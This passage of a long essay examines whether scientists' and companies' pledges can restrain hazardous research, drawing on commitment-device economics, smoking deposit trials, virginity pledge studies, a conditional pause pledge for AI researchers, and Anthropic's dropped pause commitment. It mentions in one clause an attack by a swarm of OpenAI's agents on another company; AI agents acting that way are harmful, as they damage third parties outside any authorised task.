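Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. He also notes that the man proposing the plan runs the company currently winning the race. His first point is the better one. Competition puts anyone who holds back alone at a disadvantage, which is a reason to seek common rules. Whether rivals will keep to the rules depends partly on whether they can see each other cheat, and AI research offers no signal as obvious as a hydrogen bomb test. Bethe thought a Soviet–American agreement not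 to develop the hydrogen bomb could have worked without inspectors, because neither side could trust an untested design and the other would detect a test at once.

### Whose idea of harm?

Even if scientists could overcome all these obstacles, they would still have to decide what to refuse. Ethics Alarms' *Nomination For Enshrinement in the Hall Of Bad Ethics Ideas* (2012) argues that "do no harm" suits medicine, which is dedicated to healing whoever needs it, and jokes that under such an oath scientists could not have given the world the sewing machine. Most research helps some people and may hurt others, so a scientist who took the oath would still have to weigh the benefits against the harms. Teller and Bethe disagreed about whether the hydrogen bomb would make the world safer, and both could have sworn in good faith to do no harm.

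Wolpert opposed Rotblat's oath because he thought that reliable knowledge is morally neutral and that ethical questions begin when somebody applies it. He wanted elected representatives to settle those questions, partly because experts' values may differ from the public's. Bethe also distinguished pure science from its uses, but his own work shows that the two can be hard to separate, since the calculations that might have proved the hydrogen bomb impossible were also the ones a designer needed.

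A narrower promise avoids much of the vagueness. In 1995 Bethe called on scientists everywhere to stop "creating, developing, improving and manufacturing" nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. A weapons designer would know whether she was complying, but a virologist who studies how a pathogen spreads might not.

During the Cold War, Bethe opposed a collective refusal by scientists because he feared it would make them a "superpolitical" body answerable to nobody. He later changed his mind and asked all scientists to stop because he believed the new political era had made further weapons development unnecessary.

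Organised refusal also puts pressure on colleagues who disagree. The engineer Jack Ruina had "deep concern" about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. But when academics began pressing one another to turn down its money, he urged extreme caution in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. He argued that researchers depend on their peers to judge their work, and that peers should judge its merit rather than which cause is just. A young physicist who took the money might reasonably worry that a supporter of the boycott would review her next paper.

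Ruina's objection is in tension with the claim that refusal changes little, because he worried that peer pressure does influence what people study. It also suggests a difficulty for organisers, since refusal slows a programme most when nearly everyone in a field takes part, and achieving that is likely to require the pressure he feared.

### What would count against the sceptics

The physicist Charles Gale told McGill Reporter's *At issue* (2000) that a scientists' pledge "will achieve little". Several kinds of evidence could show that he was too pessimistic. A programme might miss its deadlines or abandon a line of work after failing to replace people who refused. An employer might change its practices to win them back, or legislators might restrict the research because refusals had alerted them to it. The selection argument would be weaker if programmes became no more reckless after their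 critics left, or if those critics achieved more outside than colleagues who stayed.

Rivals might also match a company that restrained itself first. After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman committed OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to admitting independent evaluators as well. Alberto thinks a researcher's resignation from Anthropic helped lead to the essay, although Amodei gave as his reasons the speed of recent progress and an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on another company. Altman's commitment counts against the claim that competitors never follow. But evaluators only observe the work, and accepting them is a much smaller concession than slowing down.

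## The case that promises need stakes, numbers or law behind them

People often break promises when breaking them has no consequences. Bryan and colleagues cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007, though they admit it is light evidence. About half were confident of success, and 12% succeeded. On the third view, a scientist's bare promise is probably little better than a resolution, but stakes, numbers or law can make it much stronger.

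### Why anyone would bind herself

Economists often explain broken resolutions by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. In a standard model, a person multiplies all future costs and benefits by a factor β less than 1. Suppose a scientist's β is ½, and a weapons laboratory may offer her a well-paid job next year. Turning it down would cost her 10 units on the day and bring her 15 units of satisfaction later. Today both are in the future, so she halves them. Refusing seems worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, and she promises to refuse. When the offer arrives, she counts the cost in full but still halves the satisfaction. Refusing now seems worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, so she takes the job.

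An immediate penalty of more than 2.5 would keep her to her promise. A later penalty would have to exceed 5, because she would halve that too. Slow damage to a scientist's reputation may therefore do little to deter her on the day she gets the offer.

She will accept a penalty only if she expects to be tempted. Economists call people "sophisticated" if they foresee their own weakness and "naive" if they do not. A naive scientist sees no need for a penalty, and a partly naive scientist may choose a penalty that is too small. If she believes her β will be 0.6, she expects refusal to fall short by only 1 and might stake 2. She will then take the job and lose her stake.

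Some people seem to foresee temptation. In an experiment that Bryan and colleagues describe, volunteers had to avoid sugary food before a medical test and set their own fines for failing. Those who had to avoid it for six hours set an average fine of $1.49, while those who had to do so for three days set an average of $3.86.

A fine also needs a clear test of whether the person has kept her word, and preferably someone else to apply it. People can avoid the need for a judge by putting the temptation out of reach. Bryan and colleagues list everyday examples, many from the economist Thomas Schelling, such as cutting up credit cards or keeping no alcohol in the house. A physicist who lets her security clearance lapse does something similar, because she can no longer return to secret work on impulse.

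Soft commitments, which carry no material penalty, can also work. Under an American scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree to pay more into their pensions after each future pay rise, and can cancel at any time by filling in a form. At one firm, only 3 of 162 participants had dropped out by the second rise. But these employees kept their promise by doing nothing. A student who has promised never to apply to a weapons laboratory can do the same, but someone who already works there has to resign to keep such a promise, so inertia makes it harder to keep.

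### Smokers who staked their own money

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a hard commitment on the Philippine island of Mindanao. In 2006 and 2007, marketers from a local bank recruited 2,000 adult smokers in the street. They gave everyone a pamphlet on the dangers of smoking and a sheet of tips on quitting. They randomly assigned 781 smokers to be offered a contract, 603 to receive wallet-sized pictures of the harm that smoking does, and 616 to a control group.

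A smoker who accepted the contract opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar. In most cases a collector then visited him every week for six months to take further deposits, which earned no interest and which he could not withdraw. At the end the bank tested his urine for traces of nicotine. If he passed, he got all his money back. If he failed or refused the test, the bank gave the money to charity.

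Only 83 of the 781 smokers (11%) signed. Their balances reached an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months.

The offer did reduce smoking. The bank ran a surprise test after twelve months, when nobody still had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how people who took no test are counted. In the largest wave of the trial, 11.5% of those offered the contract passed, compared with 8.5% of the control group, if everyone without a test result is counted as a smoker. The pictures had no significant effect. The results for those offered the contract include the nine in ten who turned it down, so they probably understate the effect on those who signed.

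Even so, 54 of the 83 signers failed the six-month test and lost their money. Those who failed had risked less, with an average final balance of about 280 pesos compared with 1,080 for those who passed. The smokers chose their own stakes, so large deposits may have strengthened their resolve, or more determined people may simply have deposited more. Of the 29 who passed at six months, 15 failed at twelve. One woman who later relapsed worked in a bar where people kept offering her free cigarettes. She told an interviewer that fear of losing her savings had helped her resist, but that this incentive disappeared when the programme ended.

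The trial cannot separate the effect of fear of losing money from the effect of a weekly visitor who might smell smoke. Take-up was 12% among people the bank offered visits and 4% among the rest. Karlan was president of stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts, and Zinman was on its research advisory board. Random assignment and urine tests protect well against wishful reporting, but the trial is worth repeating independently.

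### Few people sign

An American trial also found that few people accept a binding device. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues compared rewards with deposits. According to CHIBE's *Testing Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), the trial involved 2,538 employees of the pharmacy chain CVS and their friends and relatives. Some could earn $800 by quitting. Others could earn $650 but had to deposit $150 of their own, which they would lose if they failed.

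Among the roughly 13.7% of people who would have accepted either a deposit or a plain reward, the proportion not smoking at six months was 13.2 percentage points higher with the deposit. But the plain reward produced more non-smokers overall because many more people accepted it. Similarly, nearly everyone who signs a strict pledge could keep it, and the pledge could still restrain a programme less than a milder one that many more people sign.

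Economic theory predicts that people who know their own weakness will want to bind themselves. Laibson (2015), who helped develop the theory, called this prediction problematic because "we see so little of it in the economy". People may not bind themselves because they are naive, or because they reasonably want to keep their options open. Milder devices are more popular. When a Philippine bank offered a savings account that locked up customers' money until a date or sum they chose, but never confiscated it, 28% opened one.

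People may also be more willing to stake money they have not yet earned. Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, offered low-income smokers in Connecticut payments for quitting. They asked one group at the start whether to put any future earnings into a deposit contract, and 26 of 59 agreed. In another group, they asked only after people had earned money, and none of the six who had done so agreed. The numbers are tiny, and the trial found no clear effect on smoking. But if the pattern is real, an AI researcher might be more willing to stake shares she has not yet received than shares she already owns.

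The smokers' figures give a rough idea of what a binding pledge might do to a research programme. If 11% of 1,000 researchers signed a contract to leave and a third of them kept it, about 37 would go. If they were as easy to replace as the staff with ordinary skills in the earlier example, the programme would lose the work of about five researchers. The loss could be larger, because resigning takes one decision instead of months of resisting a craving, or smaller, because most of the smokers wanted to stop one day, while many researchers love their work.

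### A pledge that waits for others

A researcher may also refuse to sign because stopping alone would end her career and change nothing. Conditional pledges are meant for people in her position. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted in May 2026, suggests one for staff of the leading AI companies. Each signatory would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every company on a list signed. The proposal leaves K and N open and suggests seven companies for the list: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

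Signatories would give their real names, but the organisers would keep these secret until every company had reached N. Until then, a website would show the number of signatories at each company without naming the companies. People could withdraw if their circumstances changed. After the trigger, they could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research.

Whether signing is worthwhile depends on what everyone else does. Let B be the value a researcher places on a pause, P the chance that a triggered pledge leads to one, and C what she would personally lose by stopping work. Let π be the chance that her signature is decisive and q the chance that enough others have signed without her.

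| What the others do | Chance | What she gains by signing |
|---|---|---|
| Too few sign, even with her | 1 − π − q | 0 |
| They are exactly one signature short | π | PB − C |
| Enough sign without her | q | −C |

Signing therefore pays if

π(PB − C) > qC.

If B = 100, P = 0.3, C = 10 and q = 0.2, the right-hand side is 2. When π = 0.15, the left-hand side is 0.15 × 20 = 3, so she should sign. When π = 0.05, it is 1, so she does better to keep working and let the others stop.

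An unconditional promise would be much worse for her. She would lose 10 whatever the others did, so even with π = 0.15 her net loss would be 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 5.5. Making the promise conditional removes her fear of acting alone, but she is still tempted to let others act.

That temptation grows with the size of the group. Suppose her company has 500 eligible researchers, N is 50, every other company has reached its total, and each of her colleagues independently has a 10% chance of signing. The chance that exactly 49 colleagues sign is about 6%, and the chance that at least 50 do is about 52%. With the same values of B, P and C, the two sides of the formula are about 1.2 and 5.2, so she should not sign. If N were 75, signing would be worthwhile because her signature would be decisive often enough compared with how often it would be unnecessary, but the chance of reaching 75 would be less than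 one in a thousand.

Very worried people can still have reason to sign. If a researcher values a pause at 1,000 because she fears for everyone's life, signing is worthwhile for her even when π is 0.05, since 0.05 × 290 = 14.5. The pledge should therefore attract people with the gravest fears, while the moderately concerned colleagues needed to reach N should be harder to recruit.

Requiring N signatures at every company also makes the outcome depend on the least willing one. If each of the seven companies independently had a 70% chance of reaching N, the chance that all would reach it is only about 8% (0.7⁷). Leaving out the two Chinese companies would roughly double that to 17%, but both would be free to go on working. The proposal leaves open whether to include Chinese researchers, who it says might face closer government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job. One commenter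 estimated that the less trustworthy companies were two to five months behind the leader, so a year's pause would need staff at xAI to join.

Pledges also face practical obstacles. The organisers must check where signatories work without alerting their employers, and according to the proposal itself, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Many foreign researchers in the United States depend on their employer for a visa. Those with an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. Some people also lack the savings to go months without pay. A locked savings account like the Philippine one could help them, but it would not solve the visa problem.

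After the trigger, the pledge would again depend on people keeping their word. Publishing the names would put reputations at stake, but the proposal sets no penalty and does not say who would judge whether someone had broken the pledge. It is also unclear how they would tell. An outsider could see whether a researcher had walked out, but could hardly tell whether one who stayed was making a model safer or more capable.

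According to the proposal, a public count would be useful even if it never reached N, because it would show how many people were willing to make a sacrifice. But signing requires no sacrifice while the trigger is far away, so early signatures would reveal little. Later signatures would reveal more, as the count approached N and the risk became real. A failed pledge would also, according to the proposal, strengthen the case for government action by showing that researchers are reluctant to act, but a government could just as easily conclude that they are not very worried.

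### Anthropic unties itself

Companies have also pledged to pause. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards ready if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, written by someone who helped develop the idea, gives the example of a model that could guide a malicious user through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to prevent users from getting such advice and terrorists from stealing the model. Without those protections, it could not release or even store the model.

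Anthropic adopted a pledge of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was more flexible. If a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards, the company would put further work on hold "or implement additional protocols".

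On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) describes the change as replacing a hard stop with a more flexible "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which lets the company decide whether to continue.

Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

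The classic example of a commitment device is the mast to which Odysseus had his crew tie him, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The crew refused to untie him when he begged. Anthropic had no equivalent of that crew, since it wrote its own policy and could rewrite it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. There was also no clear test of breach, whereas the Philippine smokers faced a urine test that somebody else carried out. The Carnegie primer explains that the ideal experiment, in which novices try to make and release a real weapon with a model's help, is impractical, and that a model which looks harmless in one test may show dangerous abilities when a tester words the request differently.

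The company's reasoning still deserves weight, because rivals can take over most of the work that one company gives up. Bryan and colleagues also point out that a person who abandons a plan may know more than she did when she made it, as a runner learns how much her legs hurt only by running. Anthropic may likewise have learned between 2023 and 2026 how little its restraint would influence others. But it already had strong competitors in 2023, when it promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. A promise that a company can withdraw once competition makes it hard to keep gives the public little protection in the situation it was written for.

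Anthropic could have promised to pause if its rivals did too. Conditional pledges suit companies better than individuals in one respect, because there are few enough companies that a pledge can require all of them to sign. If the pledge binds only when all have signed, q is zero, since no company can stay out and leave the others to act. Signing is then worthwhile whenever PB is greater than C. However, any one company can block the pledge by refusing to sign, and once it takes effect, each must be able to see whether the others comply.

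Law can supply the penalty and the judge that a voluntary pledge lacks. A private contract can too, but Bryan and colleagues note that it is legally binding only if the party enforcing it receives something in return, however small. A promise to the public has no such party. The Carnegie primer presents voluntary commitments partly as a way to test rules that regulators could later enforce. GovAI says that voluntary company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's pledge may therefore have had some influence on legislation, even though it did not bind Anthropic for long.

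The promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators should be easier to check than a promise to pause. An evaluator knows whether she has a building pass and access to the models, whereas nobody outside can easily tell whether a company's safeguards are "adequate". She could also judge whether the company keeps its other promises. Anthropic's policy already contained rules on external review, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them, but the company writes those rules and can change them. Both pledges are only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will keep them. If either company restricts access, the evaluators will notice first, and the public will find out only if the evaluators' contracts allow them to say so.

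## What virginity pledges show about promises to abstain

A scientist who signs a pledge might have refused the work anyway, so a list of signatories cannot show whether promising changes what people do. The best data on mass promises to abstain come from American teenagers who pledged to remain virgins until marriage. Like most scientists, they faced no material penalty for breaking their pledges, whereas the Philippine smokers stood to lose their deposits.

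The virginity pledge movement began in 1993 under the sponsorship of the Southern Baptist Church. *Promising the Future* (Bearman and Brückner, 2001) reports that more than 2.5 million adolescents had pledged by 2001. More than 80 organisations ran the pledges, and teenagers could buy pledge rings, go to stadium rallies and meet other pledgers online. *Patient Teenagers?* (Rosenbaum, 2009) points out that the federal government later counted pledges as a measure of its abstinence programmes' success, regardless of what pledgers went on to do.

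### A delay of about 18 months

Most of the evidence comes from Add Health, a representative survey of American pupils in grades 7 to 12, roughly ages 12 to 18. More than 90,000 of them filled in a questionnaire at school. Interviewers then visited 20,745 at home in 1995 and returned to 14,787 in 1996. The teenagers heard sensitive questions through earphones and responded by typing on a laptop, so that neither their parents nor the interviewer would know their answers.

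Bearman and Brückner followed 6,776 teenagers who were still virgins at the first home interview. They compared those who had "taken a public or written pledge" with those who had not, adjusting for religiosity, school grades, family, romantic relationships and many other factors. They measured the rate at which teenagers who were still virgins first had sex. Among white, Asian and Hispanic teenagers, this rate was 34% lower for pledgers, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 48%. They found no effect among black teenagers, but drew no conclusion about them because so many had already had sex before the first interview.

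Newspapers usually gave the delay as 18 months. Bearman used that figure in an interview for Beliefnet's *Virginity Pledgers Delay Sex* (2001) and called it "a pure pledge effect". The closest figures in the paper are gaps of 15 months for girls and 20 months for boys, again excluding black teenagers. But those gaps compare pledgers with everyone else without adjusting for religion or family, so 18 months probably overstates the effect of the pledge itself.

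The effect was clear only between the ages of 15½ and 17½, when pledgers' rate was about half that of other teenagers. Younger pledgers had a rate 21% lower than non-pledgers of similar age, and older pledgers 28% lower, but either difference could be due to chance.

The pledge's effect also depended on how many schoolmates of the same sex had pledged. Bearman and Brückner called a school "socially closed" if at least 83% of its pupils' opposite-sex friendships and romances were with schoolmates. About 30% of the schools were socially closed. The following table, calculated from their published coefficients for white, Asian and Hispanic teenagers, compares pledgers with nonpledgers in the same kind of school.

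| Same-sex schoolmates who had pledged | Pledgers' rate of first sex in an open school | Pledgers' rate of first sex in a closed school |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No difference | 61% lower |
| 10% | 18% lower | 48% lower |
| 20% | 33% lower | 31% lower |
| 30% | 45% lower | 8% lower |
| 40% | 55% lower | 22% higher |

Bearman and Brückner concluded that pledging works only where there are some pledgers but not too many. This conclusion combines results from two kinds of school, neither of which showed both limits. In open schools, a pledge had no effect without other pledgers, but there was no sign of an upper limit. In closed schools, there was an upper limit of about 30% pledgers, but lone pledgers delayed sex the most. There is also little evidence for the upper limit, since only eight closed schools had 30% or more pledgers, and only 85 pledgers in the sample attended them.

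They argue that the pledge works because it marks membership of a minority. Pledgers think of themselves as a distinct group, which requires both fellow members and outsiders. Once pledging becomes normal, it no longer sets anyone apart and stops influencing behaviour. Similarly, pupils were more likely to pledge the more of their schoolmates had done so, until the share reached about 40%. Above that, they became less likely to pledge as the share rose.

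A more ordinary explanation is that a growing movement attracts less committed people. Bearman and Brückner looked for school characteristics that would support this and found none, but they could not settle the question because they did not know when each teenager had pledged. They also had to explain why pledgers in the most crowded closed schools had sex sooner than nonpledgers, rather than at the same rate. They suggested that these teenagers had already waited longer than others and were catching up. If so, the pledge may have worked in those schools at an earlier age, and the ceiling is partly a result of when the interviews took place.

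### Who pledges in the first place

Teenagers choose whether to pledge, and those who do may be the ones who would have waited anyway. This is called self-selection, and it can make a useless pledge look effective. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, half are devout. By 18, 30% of the devout and 60% of the others will have had sex, and pledging makes no difference to anyone. But the devout are more likely to pledge, so a smaller share of pledgers than of non-pledgers will have had sex.

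| | Pledgers | Pledgers who have sex | Nonpledgers | Nonpledgers who have sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | 200 | 60 (30%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| Others | 50 | 30 (60%) | 450 | 270 (60%) |
| Everyone | 250 | 90 (36%) | 750 | 360 (48%) |

A researcher who compared devout pledgers with devout nonpledgers would find no gap in abstinence. If she looked only at the bottom row, she would find that the abstinence rate was 12 percentage points higher among pledgers, and she might credit the pledge for the difference.

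Pledgers differ from other teenagers before they pledge. In Rosenbaum's sample, 64% of future pledgers already expected to feel guilty if they had sex, compared with 44% of the rest, and 41% went to a religious youth group every week, compared with 18%. Bearman and Brückner had adjusted for religiosity with regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They reported that also adjusting for attitudes to sex did not change their results. Rosenbaum doubted that regression could correct for differences this large.

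She used matching instead. She started with 3,440 Add Health participants aged 15 or over who in 1995 had neither had sex nor taken a pledge. A year later, 289 of them said they had pledged. She looked for the three nonpledgers who had been most like each pledger before the pledge. This gave her a comparison group of 645 people, because one nonpledger could match several pledgers. Matches had to agree exactly on whether they expected to feel guilty about sex and whether they went to church or a youth group every week. They also had to be close on other measures, including their parents' religiosity and their own views on birth control. After matching, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 128 characteristics.

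Five years after the pledge, 73% of pledgers and 76% of their matches had had sex, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average age at first sex also did not differ significantly (21.2 for pledgers and 20.7 for their matches). Pledgers reported slightly fewer partners in the past year (1.1 compared with 1.2), but about as many over their lifetimes.

By then, 82% of the pledgers denied ever having pledged. Some may have forgotten, and others may have wanted to disown a promise they had broken or no longer believed in. In Rosenbaum's earlier work, about half of pledgers denied having pledged within a year of doing so. She suggests that nearly all pledgers may regard the pledge as nonbinding.

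Her results do not rule out an effect of pledging. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in age at first sex runs from about three months earlier for pledgers to 15 months later, so she cannot exclude a delay as long as the one Bearman and Brückner reported for girls. At the last interview, 8.7% of her comparison group said they had taken a pledge, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

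### A delay that may not last

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, did find in a different survey that pledgers started having sex later. In *Virginity Pledges Among the Willing*, Martino, Elliott and colleagues (2008) studied a national sample of 12- to 17-year-olds who were interviewed in 2001 and again one and three years later. They adjusted for differences that existed before the pledge, including attitudes. According to MedlinePlus, 42% of comparable nonpledgers started having sex during the study, compared with a third of pledgers. RAND's *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens* (2009) gives almost the same two figures for those who remained virgins, with the higher figure for pledgers. The two accounts cannot both be right, but in both, the share who abstained was about nine percentage points higher among pledgers.

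RAND's article offers two possible reasons why its researchers' findings differ from Rosenbaum's. The first is that Rosenbaum studied pledges by people aged 16 or older, while Martino and colleagues included much younger people. That explanation fits poorly with Bearman and Brückner's results, which showed a clear effect only between 15½ and 17½. The second reason is that Martino and colleagues stopped after three years, while Rosenbaum looked after five, when most pledgers and non-pledgers had had sex. A delay of some months that was clear at 17 could be barely detectable at 22.

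Unmeasured differences in who chose to pledge could also explain the disagreement, because researchers cannot adjust for what the interviewers never asked. Random assignment would solve this problem, but the randomised experiment that Congress ordered on abstinence-only education tested whole programmes rather than the act of promising. It found no change in sexual behaviour. Rosenbaum also cites a Californian study by Bersamin and colleagues, in which teenagers who had privately resolved to wait were more abstinent, while those who had taken a formal pledge were not. That result would be odd if the public promise accounted for most of a pledge's effect.

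Together, the studies make it plausible that a pledge delays sex by several months for some teenagers, but they give little reason to think that pledges often keep teenagers abstinent until marriage.

### When pledgers break the promise

In *After the promise*, Brückner and Bearman (2005) returned to the Add Health sample when its members were 18 to 24 and tested their urine for sexually transmitted infections. Pledgers had married earlier and had fewer partners, but CBS News' *Virginity Pledges Don't Cut STDs* reports that their infection rates did not differ significantly from those of nonpledgers. In an editorial on the findings, Fortenberry (2005) noted that, of the pledgers who had had intercourse, 88% first did so before marriage.

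Pledgers had fewer partners but not clearly fewer infections, and poor preparation could explain why. Bearman and Brückner found in 2001 that the odds of using contraception at first intercourse were about a third lower for pledgers. They thought it hard to imagine someone both promising to remain a virgin and carrying a condom. Among unmarried people in Rosenbaum's matched groups who had had sex, 24% of pledgers and 34% of nonpledgers had always used condoms in the past year. Pledgers were also less likely to have been to a clinic for a test, according to MDedge's *Pledges Delay Sex, Do Not Stop STDs*. Martino and colleagues found no difference in condom use, but RAND's *Virginity Pledges May Help Postpone Intercourse Among Youth* (2008) notes that they asked only about the past year, not about first intercourse.

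The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Its researchers objected that Brückner and Bearman had published only simple comparisons, without adjusting for race, sex or family background. The foundation's *Adolescent Virginity Pledges, Condom Use, and Sexually Transmitted Diseases Among Young Adults* reports that, with those adjustments, pledging predicted lower infection rates on four of five measures at the usual 95% confidence level. On the fifth, Brückner and Bearman's own measure, the result reached only the 90% level. A second Heritage paper, *Adolescent Virginity Pledges and Risky Sexual Behaviors*, found that sexually active pledgers were as likely as others to use contraception by young adulthood.

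The criticism of the simple comparisons is fair, and a small reduction in disease is possible. But family background does not capture what teenagers thought about sex before they pledged, so self-selection could produce the Heritage result too. Rosenbaum, who matched people on those attitudes, found that pledgers used contraception less and that infections did not differ significantly between the groups. Her numbers were small, however, with chlamydia in 2.4% of pledgers and 4.3% of nonpledgers. In *Virginity Pledgers Have Lower STD Rates*, Heritage's summary of both papers, Rector and Johnson also say pledge programmes have "a strong record of success", which goes well beyond a disputed difference in infection rates.

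### From teenagers to researchers

None of these studies followed scientists, so anything they suggest about research pledges is inference.

Self-selection almost certainly affects pledges against weapons work too. The students who sign are likely to be those who never wanted a job at a weapons laboratory. Testing whether the pledge changed anything would require comparing them with classmates who held the same views beforehand but did not sign. Organisers who judge a pledge by its number of signatories would repeat the government's mistake of counting virginity pledges.

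Forgetting may be a bigger problem for scientists, whose careers last decades. A student who signs at 22 may not get a tempting offer until she is 35. Annual renewal of the pledge might help, as might a public list of signatories, which would at least make it awkward to deny having signed. A more limited promise might also last better. In *Abstinence beliefs in early adolescence and sexual risk behavior two years later*, young adolescents who believed in waiting until they were mature went on to take fewer sexual risks, while belief in waiting until marriage made no detectable difference. That study measured beliefs rather than promises, but it gives a little support to pledging to avoid a line of research for five years instead of for life.

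If Bearman and Brückner are right about identity, a research pledge needs a visible group whose members meet and know who the others are. The conditional pledge for AI researchers would have no such group until it took effect, because signatories would not know who else had signed. Secrecy would protect them from their employers, but it would also deprive them of the support that seems to have helped pledgers in open schools.

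A scientist who breaks the promise might also be badly prepared. Someone who has sworn never to work on dangerous pathogens has little reason to learn how to contain them, or whom to tell if an experiment goes wrong. If she later takes such a job, she may be a less effective safeguard than a colleague who never made the promise. A booklet from the virginity pledge movement advised teenagers who broke their vow to have a medical examination and make a second pledge with a mentor. A research pledge could similarly ask signatories who end up in hazardous work to insist on precautions and report dangers.

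The comparison is weak in other respects. Teenagers have sex in private, but colleagues can often see where a scientist works and what she publishes, so she could lose their respect if she broke a pledge. This would make a research pledge stronger than a virginity pledge, except in secret programmes. On the other hand, employers can offer scientists a salary to do the work they pledged to avoid, and teenagers face no similar offer. A scientist's refusal may also achieve nothing if a rival takes the job, whereas a teenager benefits from waiting even if none of her friends wait.

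The harm from hazardous research also falls mainly on other people. Virginity pledges don't show whether a scientist would feel more bound by a promise that protects strangers than by one that protects herself, or would find it easier to break because she would not suffer the consequences.

The most awkward problem is that a research pledge has to recruit a large part of a field, because others can replace the researchers who refuse, yet in closed schools the promise was weakest where it was most popular. If a research community behaved like those schools, a pledge signed by 10% of its members would reduce the overall rate of taking up the work by about 5% (10% of members × a 48% reduction). The reduction would be about 6% if 20% signed, but only about 2% if 30% did. The overall effect would start to shrink long before the pledge had enough signatories to make replacement difficult.

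If a community behaved like the open schools, the overall reduction would rise as more people signed, from about 7% with 20% signing to 22% with 40%. A secret laboratory whose staff live and socialise together looks more like a closed school, and university biology looks more like an open one, but nobody has tested whether the distinction matters among adults at work.

A popular research pledge could also influence people without making them feel part of a minority. Once nearly everyone in a field has promised not to do something, anyone who does it may lose collaborators, funding or a place in journals, as can happen under a professional code. But pressing the last reluctant scientists to sign may produce weak promises. RAND warned that virginity pledges are unlikely to help teenagers who make them under coercion or undue peer pressure. Similarly, a scientist who signs only to keep her colleagues'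 good opinion may drop the promise when she moves to a laboratory where nobody else has made it.

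## Codes of conduct and voluntary halts in science

Scientists who break a professional promise, unlike teenagers who break a virginity pledge, can lose a grant or be refused publication if their profession has made the promise a rule and somebody enforces it. Most scientific codes have no such backing, but researchers have occasionally agreed to stop a whole line of work and then done so.

### From ideals to penalties

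During the debate on biological weapons in the mid-2000s, the sociologist Brian Rappert sorted codes for scientists by how binding they are. An aspirational code, often called a code of ethics, sets out ideals, such as using biology only for peaceful purposes. A code of conduct in the narrow sense gives researchers guidance, such as to review their projects for possible misuse. A code of practice prescribes procedures, and scientists who ignore them face penalties.

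Codes appealed to governments partly because little else was available. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001. In 2005 the treaty's members held meetings on codes of conduct for scientists. Shortly before the December meeting, a network of science academies issued a statement that the academies of more than 60 countries endorsed. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the network told scientists to refuse research with "only harmful consequences for humankind". Because of the word "only", this rule is as easy to follow as the pledge that Rotblat endorsed, which rules out only work intended to harm.

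In 2006 James Revill and Malcolm Dando, who studied biological weapons policy at the University of Bradford, proposed a Hippocratic oath for life scientists. They valued it largely as a way to teach scientists about misuse, a more modest aim than Rotblat had for his oath. This aim is plausible because many practising life scientists know little about misuse.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 are ten principles that institutions can use to write a code of conduct or add to an existing one. They grew out of a paper that China and Pakistan submitted to a treaty conference in 2016. The InterAcademy Partnership developed them with Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, after consulting experts from more than 20 countries. The guidelines leave penalties to each institution, which probably made it easier for Chinese and American experts to agree. But a scientist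 can break one of the principles without consequences unless her employer or funder has made it a rule.

American policy on dangerous biology now comes close to an enforced code of practice. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) began requiring scientists seeking federal money to state in writing whether a project would count as dangerous gain-of-function research. If funded work unexpectedly turns into such research, the lead scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A lead scientist who fails to recognise and report this can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

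A review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous. At that maximum rate, a scientist who filed four false statements would have about a 68% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75⁴). The codes in the Swiss comparison also tell researchers to report risks, but a scientist who could lose five years of funding has a stronger reason to comply. She may still lose the experiment if she reports honestly, so she is more likely to do so if she thinks a colleague or an auditor would find out anyway.

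### A code shown to software engineers

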